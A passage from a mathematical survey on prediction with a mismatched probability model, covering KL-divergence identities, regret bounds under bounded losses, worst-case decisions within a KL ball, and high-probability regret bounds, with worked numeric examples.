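where W is Brownian motion, the running total of white Gaussian noise. At every moment t he estimates X_t from the record up to t. Weissman showed that the excess squared error accumulated from time 0 to T equals twice the divergence between the true and the assumed distribution of the whole record. Adding up over time takes the place of adding up over noise levels.

If the signal never changes, watching it for a time t is equivalent to taking one reading at γ = t, so the last column of the table gives the running total. An observer who assumes N(0,4) accumulates an excess of 0.316 by time 1 and 0.584 by time 10, and the total never exceeds 0.636. If the signal keeps changing and the observer has the wrong distribution for the changes, the total can grow without limit.

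Weissman also compared this observer with one who has the same prior but waits for the complete record before estimating each X_t. The error of the observer who sees only the past equals the average error of the one who waits, taken uniformly over signal-to-noise ratios from zero to the actual one. This holds whether or not the prior is correct.

For sequential prediction, the problem about squared error becomes the familiar one of finding a single Q with a small divergence from every candidate source, now measured between distributions of the noisy record. No and Weissman (2013), in *Minimax Filtering Regret via Relations Between Information and Estimation*, showed that the best choice for the worst case is a mixture of the candidates. Its worst-case excess error is twice the largest amount of information that the record could carry about which candidate is the source. With ten candidates,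 that information is at most ln 10, so the total excess squared error is at most 2 ln 10, or about 4.6, however long the observation lasts.

The equality holds only in continuous time. For separate readings, Guo, Shamai and Verdú found that the mutual information is at least half the sum of the errors just after each reading and at most half the sum of the errors just before each reading. The corresponding bounds can fail for the divergence and the excess error due to a wrong prior. In the N(0,4) example with a single reading at γ = 1, half the excess error is 0 before the reading and 0.09 after it, and the divergence, 0.158, exceeds both.

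The equality also holds only on average. In a single run, half the accumulated excess error differs from the log-likelihood ratio between P and Q by a random amount. Venkat and Weissman showed that the variance of this difference is twice the divergence. For the constant signal observed until time 10, the divergence is 0.292 nats, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.76.

### Discrete readings and the wrong channel

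A channel gives the probability of each reading for each value of X. Gaussian noise has an adjustable γ, but a general channel with finitely many possible readings has no similar parameter. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization*, vary the number of readings instead. The observer takes a random number of readings of the same hidden X. This number has a Poisson distribution whose mean γ can be any nonnegative number. The rate at which an average changes with γ is then the average effect of one more reading.

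The loss here is the divergence from the true distribution of the next reading, given X, to the observer's forecast of it. With this loss in place of squared error, the divergence between the true and the assumed distribution of the record again equals the excess loss accumulated from 0 to γ. Atar and Weissman (2011), in *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy, and Estimation in the Poisson Channel*, proved a similar identity for signals that set the rate of random events, such as light falling on a photon detector. Gorle and Weissman's result builds on it and also covers an observer who assumes the wrong channel.

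A wrong prior and a wrong channel model lead to very different long-run losses. Suppose someone tosses the 0.7 coin once and hides it, and each reading has a 50% chance of showing the face and is otherwise blank. An observer who assumes a fair coin loses at most 0.082 nats in total, because the first reading that isn't blank reveals the face. If he also thinks that only 40% of readings are blank, he loses a further 0.020 nats on average with every reading, even after he knows the face. After 100 readings, this second mistake has added 2.0 nats to his expected loss.

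In general, Gorle and Weissman show that the total excess loss stays finite only if the observer's model contains the true distribution of readings for every possible value of X. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the number of readings. The rate is the divergence from the true distribution of readings to the closest distribution in the model (its KL projection), averaged over X.

They illustrated this with 1,000 small photographs. In each of 6,000 simulated runs, the hidden X was one of the photographs, and each reading gave a noisy value for one of its 3,072 colour components. The observers knew the collection, and about 21 readings supplied 95% of the information needed to identify the photograph. An observer who assumed too little noise still identified it, and his reconstruction error approached zero, but he continued to lose 0.029 nats on each forecast of a further reading.

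An observer can also forecast the readings correctly while misjudging the hidden signal. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and hidden, and each reading shows the wrong face 10% of the time, but the observer thinks this happens 90% of the time. He assigns the correct probabilities to the next reading, yet becomes more and more certain of the wrong face.

Chlaily, Ren and colleagues (2017) found in *Information-Estimation relationship in mismatched Gaussian channels* that errors in the prior and in the channel can cancel in the Gaussian case. The observer who assumes a signal variance of 4 instead of 1 would make the best possible estimates if he also assumed a noise variance of 4, because his estimate depends only on the ratio of the two variances. His excess squared error would then be zero at every γ, although the divergence between the true and assumed distributions of the reading would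 be 0.318 nats. Verdú's identity therefore applies only when the observer has the right noise model.

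## Decisions with bounded loss made from a wrong distribution

For most decisions the regret is not a divergence, nor does it add up to one. Someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella has only two options, and very different forecasts can lead to the same choice. The divergence still sets an upper limit. If every loss lies between 0 and L, the expected regret of the mismatched predictor, averaged over n rounds, is at most

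L √( 2 D(P‖Q) / n ).

The bound, due to Merhav and Feder, applies to every loss function with this range, even when the outcomes are dependent. Its proof is short, and each step shows where the bound can be loose.

### From divergence to regret

Consider a single round, with the past fixed. Let p and q be the distributions that P and Q give for the next outcome. Let b be the choice of the mismatched predictor and b* that of the informed predictor, the one that knows P. The expected regret in this round is

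r = E_p[ loss(b, Z) ] − E_p[ loss(b*, Z) ].

Since b is the best choice under q, the difference E_q[ loss(b*, Z) ] − E_q[ loss(b, Z) ] is zero or positive. Adding it to the right-hand side can only make that side larger, as Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, does in his proof:

r ≤ Σ_z ( p(z) − q(z) ) ( loss(b, z) − loss(b*, z) ).

The second bracket lies between −L and L, so r is at most L times the sum of |p(z) − q(z)|. That sum is twice the total variation distance v, because p exceeds q by a total of v on some outcomes and falls short by the same total on the others. Hence r ≤ 2Lv. The factor of 2 appears because the wrong distribution can make b look better than it is by up to Lv and b* look worse than it is by up to Lv.

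Pinsker's inequality now replaces total variation with the divergence d from p to q:

v ≤ √(d/2).

To see why it holds, suppose first that there are only two outcomes, and let p and q stand for the two probabilities of heads. Then v = |p − q|, and the claim is that d − 2(p − q)² is never negative. The expression is zero at q = p. Its derivative with respect to q is

(q − p) · ( 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4 ),

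and since q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The expression therefore cannot fall as q moves away from p in either direction. If there are more than two outcomes, take the event on which the two distributions differ most and record only whether it occurs. This leaves v unchanged. It cannot increase the divergence, because by the chain rule the full divergence is the divergence for that event plus the expected divergence for the remaining detail. The two-outcome case then gives the result.

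For one round we now have r ≤ L√(2d). Over n rounds, write d_t for the divergence in round t, which depends on the past. The square root is a concave function, so an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Together with the chain rule, this gives

(1/n) Σ_t E_P[ L√(2d_t) ] ≤ L √( (2/n) Σ_t E_P[d_t] ) = L √( 2 D(P‖Q) / n ).

Applying Pinsker's inequality to each round gives a tighter bound than applying it once to the whole sequence, which would limit the average regret only to L√(2D(P‖Q)), without the division by n.

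Frey and colleagues restate the bound as L√(D(P‖Q)/2n), which is half as large, and attribute the survey's extra factor of 2 to base-2 logarithms. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 is a counterexample to the smaller bound. If Q puts the chance of heads just below 0.5, the mismatched predictor guesses tails and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, so its regret is 0.20 a round. The divergence is about 0.020 nats a round, which makes the larger bound 0.201 and the smaller one 0.100.

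The total expected regret is at most L√(2nD(P‖Q)). If L = 1 and Q's forecasts improve quickly enough to keep the total divergence below 5 nats, the average regret is at most 0.1 over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100,000. If Q's error is instead the same in every round, the bound on the average regret does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

Merhav and Feder conclude from this that if a distribution predicts well under log loss, meaning that its divergence per round goes to zero, it also leads to good decisions under every bounded loss. A forecaster can therefore choose Q without knowing what decisions people will base on it. A later section covers how to find such a Q for a whole family of sources.

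Because the loss is bounded, regret can be small even when the divergence is infinite. The forecaster who mistook the 0.99 coin for a two-headed one had infinite expected log loss. Under 0-1 loss he guesses heads, which is the best guess, so he has no regret. The bound in terms of the divergence is infinite in this case, but the intermediate bound 2Lv still limits his regret to 0.02 a toss.

### When the bound is tight

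The 0.6 coin nearly attains the bound because each inequality in the proof is close to an equality in this case. The two guesses have almost the same expected loss under Q, so adding the difference changes almost nothing. One guess is better by the full amount L on heads, and the other is better by L on tails. Pinsker's inequality is close to an equality for probabilities near 1/2. The divergence is the same in every round, so the average of the square roots equals the square root of the average.

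Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, constructs a problem in which a learner cannot escape this by studying past outcomes. In a version with concrete numbers, each round has its own coin, which lands heads with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, and the learner gives equal weight to all 2ⁿ possible patterns of n coins. Earlier tosses give no information about the next coin, so the learner's forecast is always 1/2. If the learner breaks the tie by always guessing tails, and every coin happens to favour heads, its regret is 0.02 a round. The divergence is 0.0002 nats a round, which makes the bound 0.02 as well.

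Every predictor has regret of at least 0.01 a round on some pattern, because averaged over all the patterns it is wrong half the time, while a predictor that knows the pattern is wrong 49% of the time. Hutter did not know whether the remaining gap of a factor of 2 can be closed.

So the square-root bound cannot be improved in general. Improving it takes an assumption about the source or about the loss.

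### Decision margins

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and the learner assumes 1/4. The divergence is 0.017 nats a toss, and the bound on regret under 0-1 loss is 0.19 a toss. The actual regret is zero, because both probabilities lead to the guess "tails" on every toss.

With unequal losses, the point at which the decision changes can be far from 1/2. Hutter gives this table of losses for someone who is about to go out:

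| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wear sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of rain is s, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2s with the umbrella and s with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when s is above 1/8. The weatherman forecast a 70% chance of rain when the true chance was 40%. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on regret is 0.62, and his regret from announcing "rain" was 0.2. Someone who uses his forecast to choose between the umbrella and the sunglasses has no regret, because the umbrella is better at both 40% and 70%.

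A guaranteed margin makes it possible to prove a better bound. Take two outcomes and 0-1 loss, and suppose that the source's probability of heads is always at least m away from 1/2. In a round where it is g away, a wrong guess adds 2g to the expected loss. To cause that wrong guess, Q's forecast has to be at 1/2 or on the other side of it, so by Pinsker's inequality the divergence in that round is at least 2g². The regret is therefore at most d/g, and hence at most d/m. Summing over the rounds,

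total expected regret ≤ D(P‖Q) / m.

Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains this bound. Hutter had earlier shown that the regret stays finite in this case, with 1/m² in place of 1/m.

For coins that land on one side with probability at least 0.6, m is 0.1. If the total divergence is at most 5 nats, the total regret is at most 50 wrong guesses. The square-root bound is smaller than this for the first 250 rounds, but it reaches 1,000 by round 100,000. A source whose probabilities keep returning to near 1/2 has no such margin. Each wrong guess about it adds little regret, but a very small error in Q is enough to cause one.

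The square root also disappears when the best prediction changes smoothly with Q. Under squared loss, the expected regret in a round is the square of the difference between the means of p and q. For outcomes between 0 and 1, that difference is at most v, so the regret is at most v², which is at most d/2 by Pinsker's inequality. The total regret over any number of rounds is therefore at most D(P‖Q)/2. For the 0.7 coin assumed to be fair, the regret is 0.04 a toss and the bound d/2 is 0.041, while the square-root bound is 0.41. Merhav and Feder warned that their bound might not be tight, and pointed to linear predictors under squared error whose regret shrinks much faster than the bound does. Absolute loss behaves like 0-1 loss here, because the best forecast jumps between 0 and 1 when Q crosses 1/2.

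### When the informed predictor rarely loses

The square-root bound takes no account of how hard the source is to predict. It is the same for a source that lets an informed predictor be right every time and for one that leaves him guessing. Hutter proved a bound that does distinguish them. Let A be the expected total loss of the predictor that knows P, with losses between 0 and 1, and write D for D(P‖Q). Then

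total expected regret ≤ D + √(4AD + D²) ≤ 2D + 2√(AD).

For losses between 0 and L, the first bound becomes LD + √(4LAD + L²D²). This inequality holds for any Q. Hutter states it for a mixture of candidate sources, but the mixture matters only for keeping D small.

For 0-1 loss the proof takes a few lines. Let R be the total expected regret and N the expected number of rounds in which the mismatched and the informed predictor make different guesses. Only these rounds contribute to R, and each contributes at most √(2d_t), so by the same concavity argument as before R ≤ √(2ND). When two guesses differ, at least one of them is wrong. N is therefore at most the sum of the two predictors' expected errors, which is (A + R) + A. This gives

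R² ≤ 2(R + 2A)D,

and solving the quadratic inequality for R gives the first bound. For general losses Hutter's argument is longer. He proves the weaker form, 2D + 2√(AD), in full. For the stronger form he says that his proof relies partly on numerical or graphical analysis, and he puts off publishing it.

With 10,000 rounds and a total divergence of 5 nats, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Informed predictor's expected loss | Square-root bound on regret | Hutter's bound on regret |
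|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 10 |
| 100 | 316 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 147 |
| 5,000 | 316 | 321 |

Hutter's bound is much smaller when the informed predictor does well. It stops being smaller only when the informed predictor averages a loss of about 1/2 per round, which under 0-1 loss with two outcomes means the source is pure noise.

The bound in the first row is 2D for any number of rounds. If the source produces one fixed sequence with certainty, a slightly better bound holds under 0-1 loss, and its proof is elementary. Whenever the mismatched predictor guesses wrong, Q gave the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss in that round was at least ln 2. The total log loss on the fixed sequence is exactly D, so the number of wrong guesses is at most D/ln 2, or about 1.44D. A learner with a total divergence of 10 nats on such a sequence makes at most 14 mistakes over any number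 of rounds, whereas the square-root bound would allow 4,472 in the first million.

When losses are unequal, Q's errors can cause regret even if the informed predictor has zero loss. Suppose that taking a precaution gives a loss of 0.01 if there is no accident and 0 if there is one, while going without it gives a loss of 0 or 1 respectively. The accident is in fact impossible, but Q gives it a probability of 0.01. Under Q, the expected loss is 0.0099 with the precaution and 0.01 without it, so the mismatched predictor takes the precaution and loses 0.01 in every round. The divergence is also about 0.01 nats a round, so Hutter's bound of 2D is about twice the actual regret, and the square-root bound is about fourteen times the regret. The example is a special case of one that Hutter uses for another purpose. Under 0-1 loss, his bound still holds if D is replaced by the sum of the squared differences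 between the probabilities, which is never more than D. Here that sum is only 0.0002 a round, too small to account for the regret, so D cannot be replaced this way for general losses.

We can compare all three bounds using a game that Hutter describes. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. He picks one for each round by a fixed rule that the players do not know. A bet on a colour costs $3, and a correct bet pays $5. A player who knew the rule would bet on the more likely colour and gain a third of a dollar a round on average. A player who relies on Q sometimes bets on the less likely colour, which lowers the chance of being correct in that round from 2/3 to 1/3.

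The number of rounds this player needs to be sure of an expected profit is proportional to D, the total divergence. According to the square-root bound, 450D rounds are enough, and Hutter's bound lowers this to 330D. The dice allow a tighter bound because the chance of black is always 1/6 away from 1/2. This limits the total regret to 6D wrong guesses, or $30D in lost payments, which an average gain of a third of a dollar a round makes up for after 90D rounds. With a total divergence of 10 nats, the three bounds are 4,500, 3,300 and 900 rounds. Hutter attributes the long wait to noise, because each bet swings the player's money by $5, fifteen times the advantage the player is trying to exploit. These figures are for expected profit, and luck may delay or hasten the actual profit in a single run.

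### Choosing for the worst source nearby

So far the learner has acted as if Q were true, and the bounds have limited how much this can add to his expected loss. If he knows that Q may be wrong, he can take this into account when he decides. Suppose he knows only that D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, so that P lies in a KL ball of radius ε around Q. For each decision, he can compute the largest expected loss over all sources in the ball, and then choose the decision for which it is smallest.

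Searching through all the distributions in the ball would be impractical, but a formula reduces the search to a single number λ:

max over P with D(P‖Q) ≤ ε of E_P[loss] = min over λ > 0 of { λ ln E_Q[ e^(loss/λ) ] + λε }.

To derive it, give each outcome a new probability proportional to Q(z)e^(loss(z)/λ), which makes costly outcomes more likely. Call this distribution Q_λ. The divergence from any P to Q_λ cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

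0 ≤ D(P‖Q_λ) = D(P‖Q) − E_P[loss]/λ + ln E_Q[ e^(loss/λ) ].

Rearranging gives E_P[loss] ≤ λ ln E_Q[ e^(loss/λ) ] + λD(P‖Q). Every source P in the ball has D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, so λ ln E_Q[ e^(loss/λ) ] + λε is an upper bound on its expected loss for every λ. The source Q_λ attains this bound when D(Q_λ‖Q) = ε. If the ball is so large that no λ satisfies this equation, the worst source puts all its probability on the outcomes with the largest loss.

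Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.10 under Q and ε = 0.02. The minimum is at λ = 1.74, where the odds of an error are 1.78 times as high as under Q, and the worst-case error rate is about 0.165. The classifier could be that bad, because a true rate of 0.165 has a divergence of 0.02 from the assumed rate. Pinsker's inequality alone gives a looser limit of 0.20.

With the same numbers, allowing for error in Q can change a decision. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 10% prefers sunglasses, with an expected loss of 0.10, to an umbrella, with 0.12. If he allows for ε = 0.02, the chance of rain could be as high as 16.5%. The worst-case losses are then 0.165 for the sunglasses and 0.133 for the umbrella, so he takes the umbrella. This raises his expected loss by 0.02 if the chance of rain really is 10%, and lowers it by 0.032 if it is 16.5%. For 0-1 loss with two outcomes,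 allowing for error doesn't change the decision, because predicting the more probable outcome under Q also has the smaller worst-case chance of being wrong.

The decision with the smallest worst-case loss may not have the smallest worst-case regret. The ball also contains sources with less rain than Q, down to a chance of about 4.6%. For these sources the umbrella is the wrong choice, with a regret of up to 0.063. The greatest regret from the sunglasses is only 0.032, at a 16.5% chance of rain, so the original decision was safer when judged by regret. Two learners with the same Q and ε can therefore choose differently if one wants to avoid heavy losses and the other wants to stay close to the informed predictor.

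The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have applied this kind of worst-case reasoning to macroeconomics, where a central bank, for example, has to set policy with a model it doesn't fully trust. One version of their approach replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. An imaginary opponent chooses P to raise the loss, but is penalized λ for every nat of divergence from Q. For a given decision, the formula matches each radius to a value of λ. In the classifier example, a radius of 0.02 corresponds to a λ of 1.74.

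A common objection is that the radius, or the price, is hard to justify. We can't tell from Q alone how wrong it might be, yet the decision can depend on the answer. In the umbrella example, the cautious choice changes when ε passes 0.0032. With a much larger radius, the learner prepares for sources that nobody considers plausible.

Hansen and Sargent respond by choosing the radius according to which alternatives the available data could have ruled out. With 100 days of records, a statistical test deciding between a 10% and a 16.5% chance of rain is wrong about one time in six, and with 1,000 days, about one time in a thousand. A radius of 0.02 is reasonable for someone with 100 days of records but too cautious for someone with 1,000. This works as long as the future resembles the past. If the climate changes after the records end, even a very long record does not limit how far the new source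 may be from Q.

Another reply is to find the radius at which the decision changes instead of choosing one in advance. A divergence of 0.0032 nats means little to most people, but in the example it corresponds to a 12.5% chance of rain instead of 10%, and someone who knows the local weather can judge whether the forecast could be off by that much. However, no choice of radius protects against an outcome to which Q gives probability zero. Every source that can produce that outcome has infinite divergence from Q, so the ball contains none of them and the learner does not prepare for it.

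## How large the regret can be in a single run

The bounds in the previous section limit the regret averaged over every sequence the source might produce, but anyone who deploys a predictor sees only one of those sequences. Suppose a sepsis alarm does as well as one that uses the true probabilities in 95 out of 100 hospitals, but misclassifies 80 more patients per hundred in the other five. The average regret is 0.04 per patient, although it is 0 in each of the 95 hospitals and 0.8 in each of the other five.

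Regret can also be negative, as Frey and colleagues stress, which makes an average even less informative. For example, regret per round that lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0.04 could be 0.5 in about 69% of runs and −1 in the rest. In February 2026, Frey and colleagues therefore published bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the permitted failure probability δ. Earlier work had such bounds for independent outcomes or for learners with expert advice, but they know of no earlier ones for dependent sequences without expert advice. If the source always produces the same sequence, the regret in a single run equals the average, so the older bounds on the average are enough.

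### Distances along the actual path

Let v_t be the total variation distance between the distributions that P and Q give for outcome t, given the past. Because the past differs from run to run, v_t can too. Let V̂ be the average of v_t over the n rounds of the actual run.

Given the past, the expected regret in round t is at most 2Lv_t, as the previous section showed. The proof keeps a running total of the actual regret minus this allowance:

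M_t = Σ_{s≤t} [ loss(b_s, z_s) − loss(b*_s, z_s) − 2Lv_s ].

Whatever the past, the expected next change in M is zero or negative. A process with this property is a supermartingale. The capital of a gambler who only ever finds fair or unfavourable bets is another example. He may be ahead after n bets, but if his stakes are limited he is unlikely to be far ahead. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. If every step lies in a range of width c, then for any ε > 0

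Pr( M_n ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −2ε² / (nc²) ).

The regret in one round lies between −L and L, and the allowance lies between 0 and 2L. Each step of M is therefore between −3L and L, so c = 4L. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret per round < 2L V̂ + 2√2 L √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

The last term accounts for unlucky outcomes. It grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the term is 0.049 for δ = 0.05 and only 0.105 for δ equal to one in a million. The term could be halved. Once the past is known, v_t is a fixed number, so the next step of M has a range of width 2L, and the version of the inequality that Frey and colleagues state allows this smaller width.

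This bound is enough in some problems, such as those where the rounds are independent under both P and Q, so v_t is the same in every run. For the 0.6 coin and a learner who thinks it very slightly favours tails, V̂ is about 0.1 in every run. Over 10,000 tosses, the regret therefore stays below 0.25 a toss with probability at least 95%, and below 0.28 with probability at least 99.9%. The expected regret is 0.20 a toss.

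### From the path to the divergence

Usually V̂ varies with the run, and nobody can compute it without knowing P, even after the run. But the learner may have an upper bound on D(P‖Q), which by the chain rule equals the sum of the one-step divergences d_t, averaged over all runs. Pinsker's inequality, applied in each round, gives V̂ ≤ √( Σ d_t / 2n ) within a single run. The remaining question is how far Σ d_t can exceed its average.

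Markov's inequality gives a crude answer: a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Frey and colleagues allow a failure probability of δ/2 for this step and δ/2 for bad luck with the outcomes. Except with probability δ/2, then, Σ d_t is below 2D(P‖Q)/δ, and the bound becomes

regret per round < 2L √( D(P‖Q) / (nδ) ) + 2√2 L √( ln(2/δ) / n ).

Markov's inequality multiplies the divergence by a factor proportional to 1/δ. Pinsker's inequality then takes the square root, so the factor becomes proportional to 1/√δ. Applying them in the opposite order gives a worse bound here. Frey and colleagues also prove a version that applies Markov's inequality directly to V̂, and its leading term is 4L/δ times the expected value of V̂.

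For an example, let L = 1, n = 10,000 and D(P‖Q) = ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The bound on the average regret is then 0.037 a round. The bounds for a single run are:

| Permitted failure probability δ | Term with the divergence | Term for bad luck | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.049 | 0.215 |
| 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.054 | 0.289 |
| 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.591 |
| 0.001 | 1.662 | 0.078 | 1.740 |

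At δ = 0.05 the bound is nearly eight times the bound on the average. At δ = 0.001 it is useless, since the regret per round cannot exceed 1. We would need fifty times as many rounds to bring the divergence term back to 0.235 at that level of confidence. If we know only D, the version with the steps reversed is useless even at δ = 0.05, where its leading term is about 1.49.

The proof's bound of 0.289 is looser than it needs to be. Halving the luck term and splitting the failure probability unevenly, with 0.049 for Markov's inequality and 0.001 for bad luck, lowers it to about 0.21. The factor 1/√δ remains, but it may also be unnecessary, because Markov's inequality uses only the mean, and in many problems a more careful argument replaces such a factor with a logarithm.

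### Almost always harmless

Frey and colleagues show that no such argument exists here without further assumptions. Their counterexample has three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and uses 0-1 loss. Under Q, the outcomes are independent, and each is 0 with probability δ ≤ 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and 1 otherwise. Under the source P, the first outcome has the same distribution as under Q. If it is 0, every later outcome is 2. Otherwise, the later outcomes also have the same distribution as under Q.

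The mismatched predictor always guesses 1, because 1 is the most probable outcome under Q. The informed predictor does the same unless the first outcome is 0, in which case it guesses 2 in every later round and is always right. The regret is therefore zero with probability 1 − δ and n − 1 with probability δ. Since both predictors make the same first guess, n − 1 is the largest regret possible.

The divergence comes entirely from the rare runs. Each of the n − 1 later rounds in such a run adds ln 8 nats, so

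D(P‖Q) = (n − 1) δ ln 8.

Replacing 1/√δ with √ln(1/δ) would make the bound false. With δ = 0.001, √(D(P‖Q)/n) is about 0.046, so the new leading term would be 2 × 0.046 × 2.63, or 0.24, and the luck term would vanish as n grows. But the regret is close to 1 in one run out of a thousand.

The same example rules out any bound of the form C √(D(P‖Q)/n) / δ^β with β below 1/2, for any constant C, even with an added term that goes to zero slowly as n grows. In the example, the leading term of such a bound goes to zero as δ shrinks, while the regret in the bad runs stays near 1. For the same reason, a bound based on the expected value of V̂ needs a factor of at least 1/δ.

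The divergence in this construction grows in proportion to n, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the example above, where the divergence was 6.9 nats over 10,000 rounds, but a variant does. Let the first outcome be a warning light that comes on with probability 0.05 under both P and Q. P and Q differ only if it comes on, in which case the remaining outcomes are coin tosses that land heads with probability 0.583 under P and just below 0.5 under Q. The total divergence is about 6.9 nats. In the 5% of runs with the light on, the mismatched predictor guesses tails and its regret is about 0.17 a round, give or take 0.01. A valid bound for these values of D, n and δ therefore can't be much below 0.15, and the 0.21 obtained above is not far above that.

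Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, apply a similar construction to sources with small prior weight. Their learner is a trained network that approximates a mixture of many sources, and η is the divergence in bits from the mixture to the network. They choose an opening sequence that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under one source, and replace the network's next N forecasts with uniform guesses. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, replacing 10,000 forecasts adds at most 0.01 bits to η. But when the data come from the source that always begins this way, all 10,000 forecasts are useless. Li and Teng prove that the extra squared error on a source with prior weight w can be of order η/w, although the prior-weighted average over sources is only of order η. The factor 1/w corresponds to 1/δ in Markov's inequality.

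### Assumptions that give a better bound

Frey and colleagues leave open which extra assumptions would bring the dependence on δ down to a logarithm. Older results supply one. Suppose that for some w > 0

Q(z₁, …, zₙ) ≥ w P(z₁, …, zₙ) for every sequence.

If a mixture Q includes the source P with prior weight w, then Q gives every outcome at least w times the probability that P gives it. The regret under log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) in every run. This is much stronger than limiting D(P‖Q) to ln(1/w), because D(P‖Q) is only the expected regret.

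Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, work with the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts in round t,

h_t = Σ_z ( √p(z) − √q(z) )²,

where p and q are again the distributions that P and Q give for the next outcome. Their proof introduces a third forecast, r, proportional to √(pq). Since Σ √(pq) = 1 − h_t/2, which is at most e^(−h_t/2), dividing by this sum gives r ≥ √(pq) e^(h_t/2). Multiplying over the rounds produces a distribution R over whole sequences with

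R ≥ √(PQ) · e^(½ Σ h_t) ≥ √w · P · e^(½ Σ h_t).

The probabilities under R sum to 1, so the expected value of e^(½ Σ h_t) under P is at most 1/√w. Markov's inequality now enters again, but this time it applies to an exponential. Taking logarithms turns its factor 1/δ into an added term: with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ h_t ≤ ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ).

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, state the result in this form and call it essentially unimprovable. They also note that v_t ≤ √h_t, which links it to the supermartingale bound. Dividing the failure probability in two as before gives

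regret per round < 2L √( (ln(1/w) + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n ) + 2√2 L √( ln(2/δ) / n ).

With w = 1/1000 and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.13 for δ = 0.05 and 0.17 for δ = 0.001. The general bound gave 0.29 and 1.74.

The three-outcome example violates the assumption because, in the bad run 0, 2, 2, …, the probability under Q shrinks by a factor of 8 relative to the probability under P in every round after the first, so no fixed w works as n grows. A small change to Q fixes this. With δ = 0.05, the learner gives weight 0.999 to the old Q and 0.001 to the source. Each 2 in the bad run then multiplies the odds in favour of the source by 8. After four 2s the learner switches to guessing 2, and its regret for the run is 4 instead of n − 1.

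The bound can be much smaller for Hellinger distance than for d_t. Under the same assumption, Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Σ d_t is at most e · ln(6/δ) · ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w) ), and that a product of two logarithms is unavoidable. For w = 1/1000 and a failure probability of 0.025, Markov's inequality limits Σ d_t to 276 nats and their bound limits it to 168, whereas Σ h_t is at most 14.3.

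Their example of a large Σ d_t is a learner who starts with equal weights on a coin being fair and being two-headed, when it is in fact fair. If the first ten tosses are all heads, which happens in one run out of 1,024, the learner's forecast for tails falls to about 1 in 2,050. Over the first eleven forecasts of such a run, the divergences add up to 16.4 nats but the squared Hellinger distances add up to only 4.1, because h_t stays bounded however extreme the forecast becomes. For a single run, a bound that goes through the KL divergence can therefore be much looser than one that uses the squared Hellinger distance directly.

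In a family with a continuous parameter, such as all possible coins, a single member usually has prior weight zero. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) shows that the limit on Σ h_t still holds in this case, with R in place of ln(1/w), if the source belongs to the family and the learner's regret under log loss against the best member never exceeds R. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the same result in textbook form. For a finite family, it sets R to the logarithm of the number of members, so 1,000 candidates give the same figures as a prior weight of 1/1000.

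### The simulation

Frey and colleagues also ran their predictor on simulated data from a binary Markov chain with memory 3, so the probability of the next outcome depends on the last three. Eight such triples are possible, so the chain is described by eight probabilities, which the learner did not know. Its Q was a mixture of all chains of this kind with a uniform prior. The loss was 0-1, and the learner guessed the outcome that was more probable under Q. Computing Q exactly requires an integral over the eight probabilities, which the program approximated by random sampling. On an ordinary laptop, one prediction took between a few seconds and a few minutes, depending on how many outcomes the learner had already seen.

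Over 4,000 runs of up to 300 rounds, the mean regret per round came close to zero. The quantiles, the levels that the regret stayed below in a given share of the runs, also approached zero, but considerably more slowly. A user who looked only at the mean would have been too optimistic about an unlucky run, as the theory predicts.

The experiment is a weak test of the bound. At 300 rounds and δ = 0.05, the luck term alone is 0.31, so the theorem would allow a large regret even if Q were equal to P. The experiment also has too few runs to tell us much about very rare failures. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run has about a two-in-three chance of never occurring in 4,000 runs.

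More importantly, the source was in the learner's family, which consisted of all two-state chains with a memory of at most three, and the learner's prior covered every one of them. In this favourable case, the regret under log loss grows slowly in every run and depends logarithmically on δ. The simulation has no runs like the rare ones in the three-outcome example, where the source starts to behave in a way that Q cannot learn. It also does not test a chain with a memory of four, or one whose probabilities change halfway through.

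## Predicting a source that belongs to a known family

A learner that knows only which family the source belongs to, such as the Markov chains in the simulation, can still keep the mismatch small. It predicts with a mixture of the family's members, and the earlier bounds then apply whichever member is the source.

### The cost of not knowing which member it is

A mixture predictor uses a weighted average of the members:

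Q(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σ_θ w_θ P_θ(z₁, …, zₙ),

where the prior weights w_θ are positive and sum to 1. Suppose the source P is a member with weight w. The sum contains the term wP and nothing negative, so

Q ≥ wP for every sequence, and therefore ln(P/Q) ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging over the sequences that P produces gives D(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1/w).

The number of rounds does not appear in this bound, so the forecasts have to approach the true probabilities.

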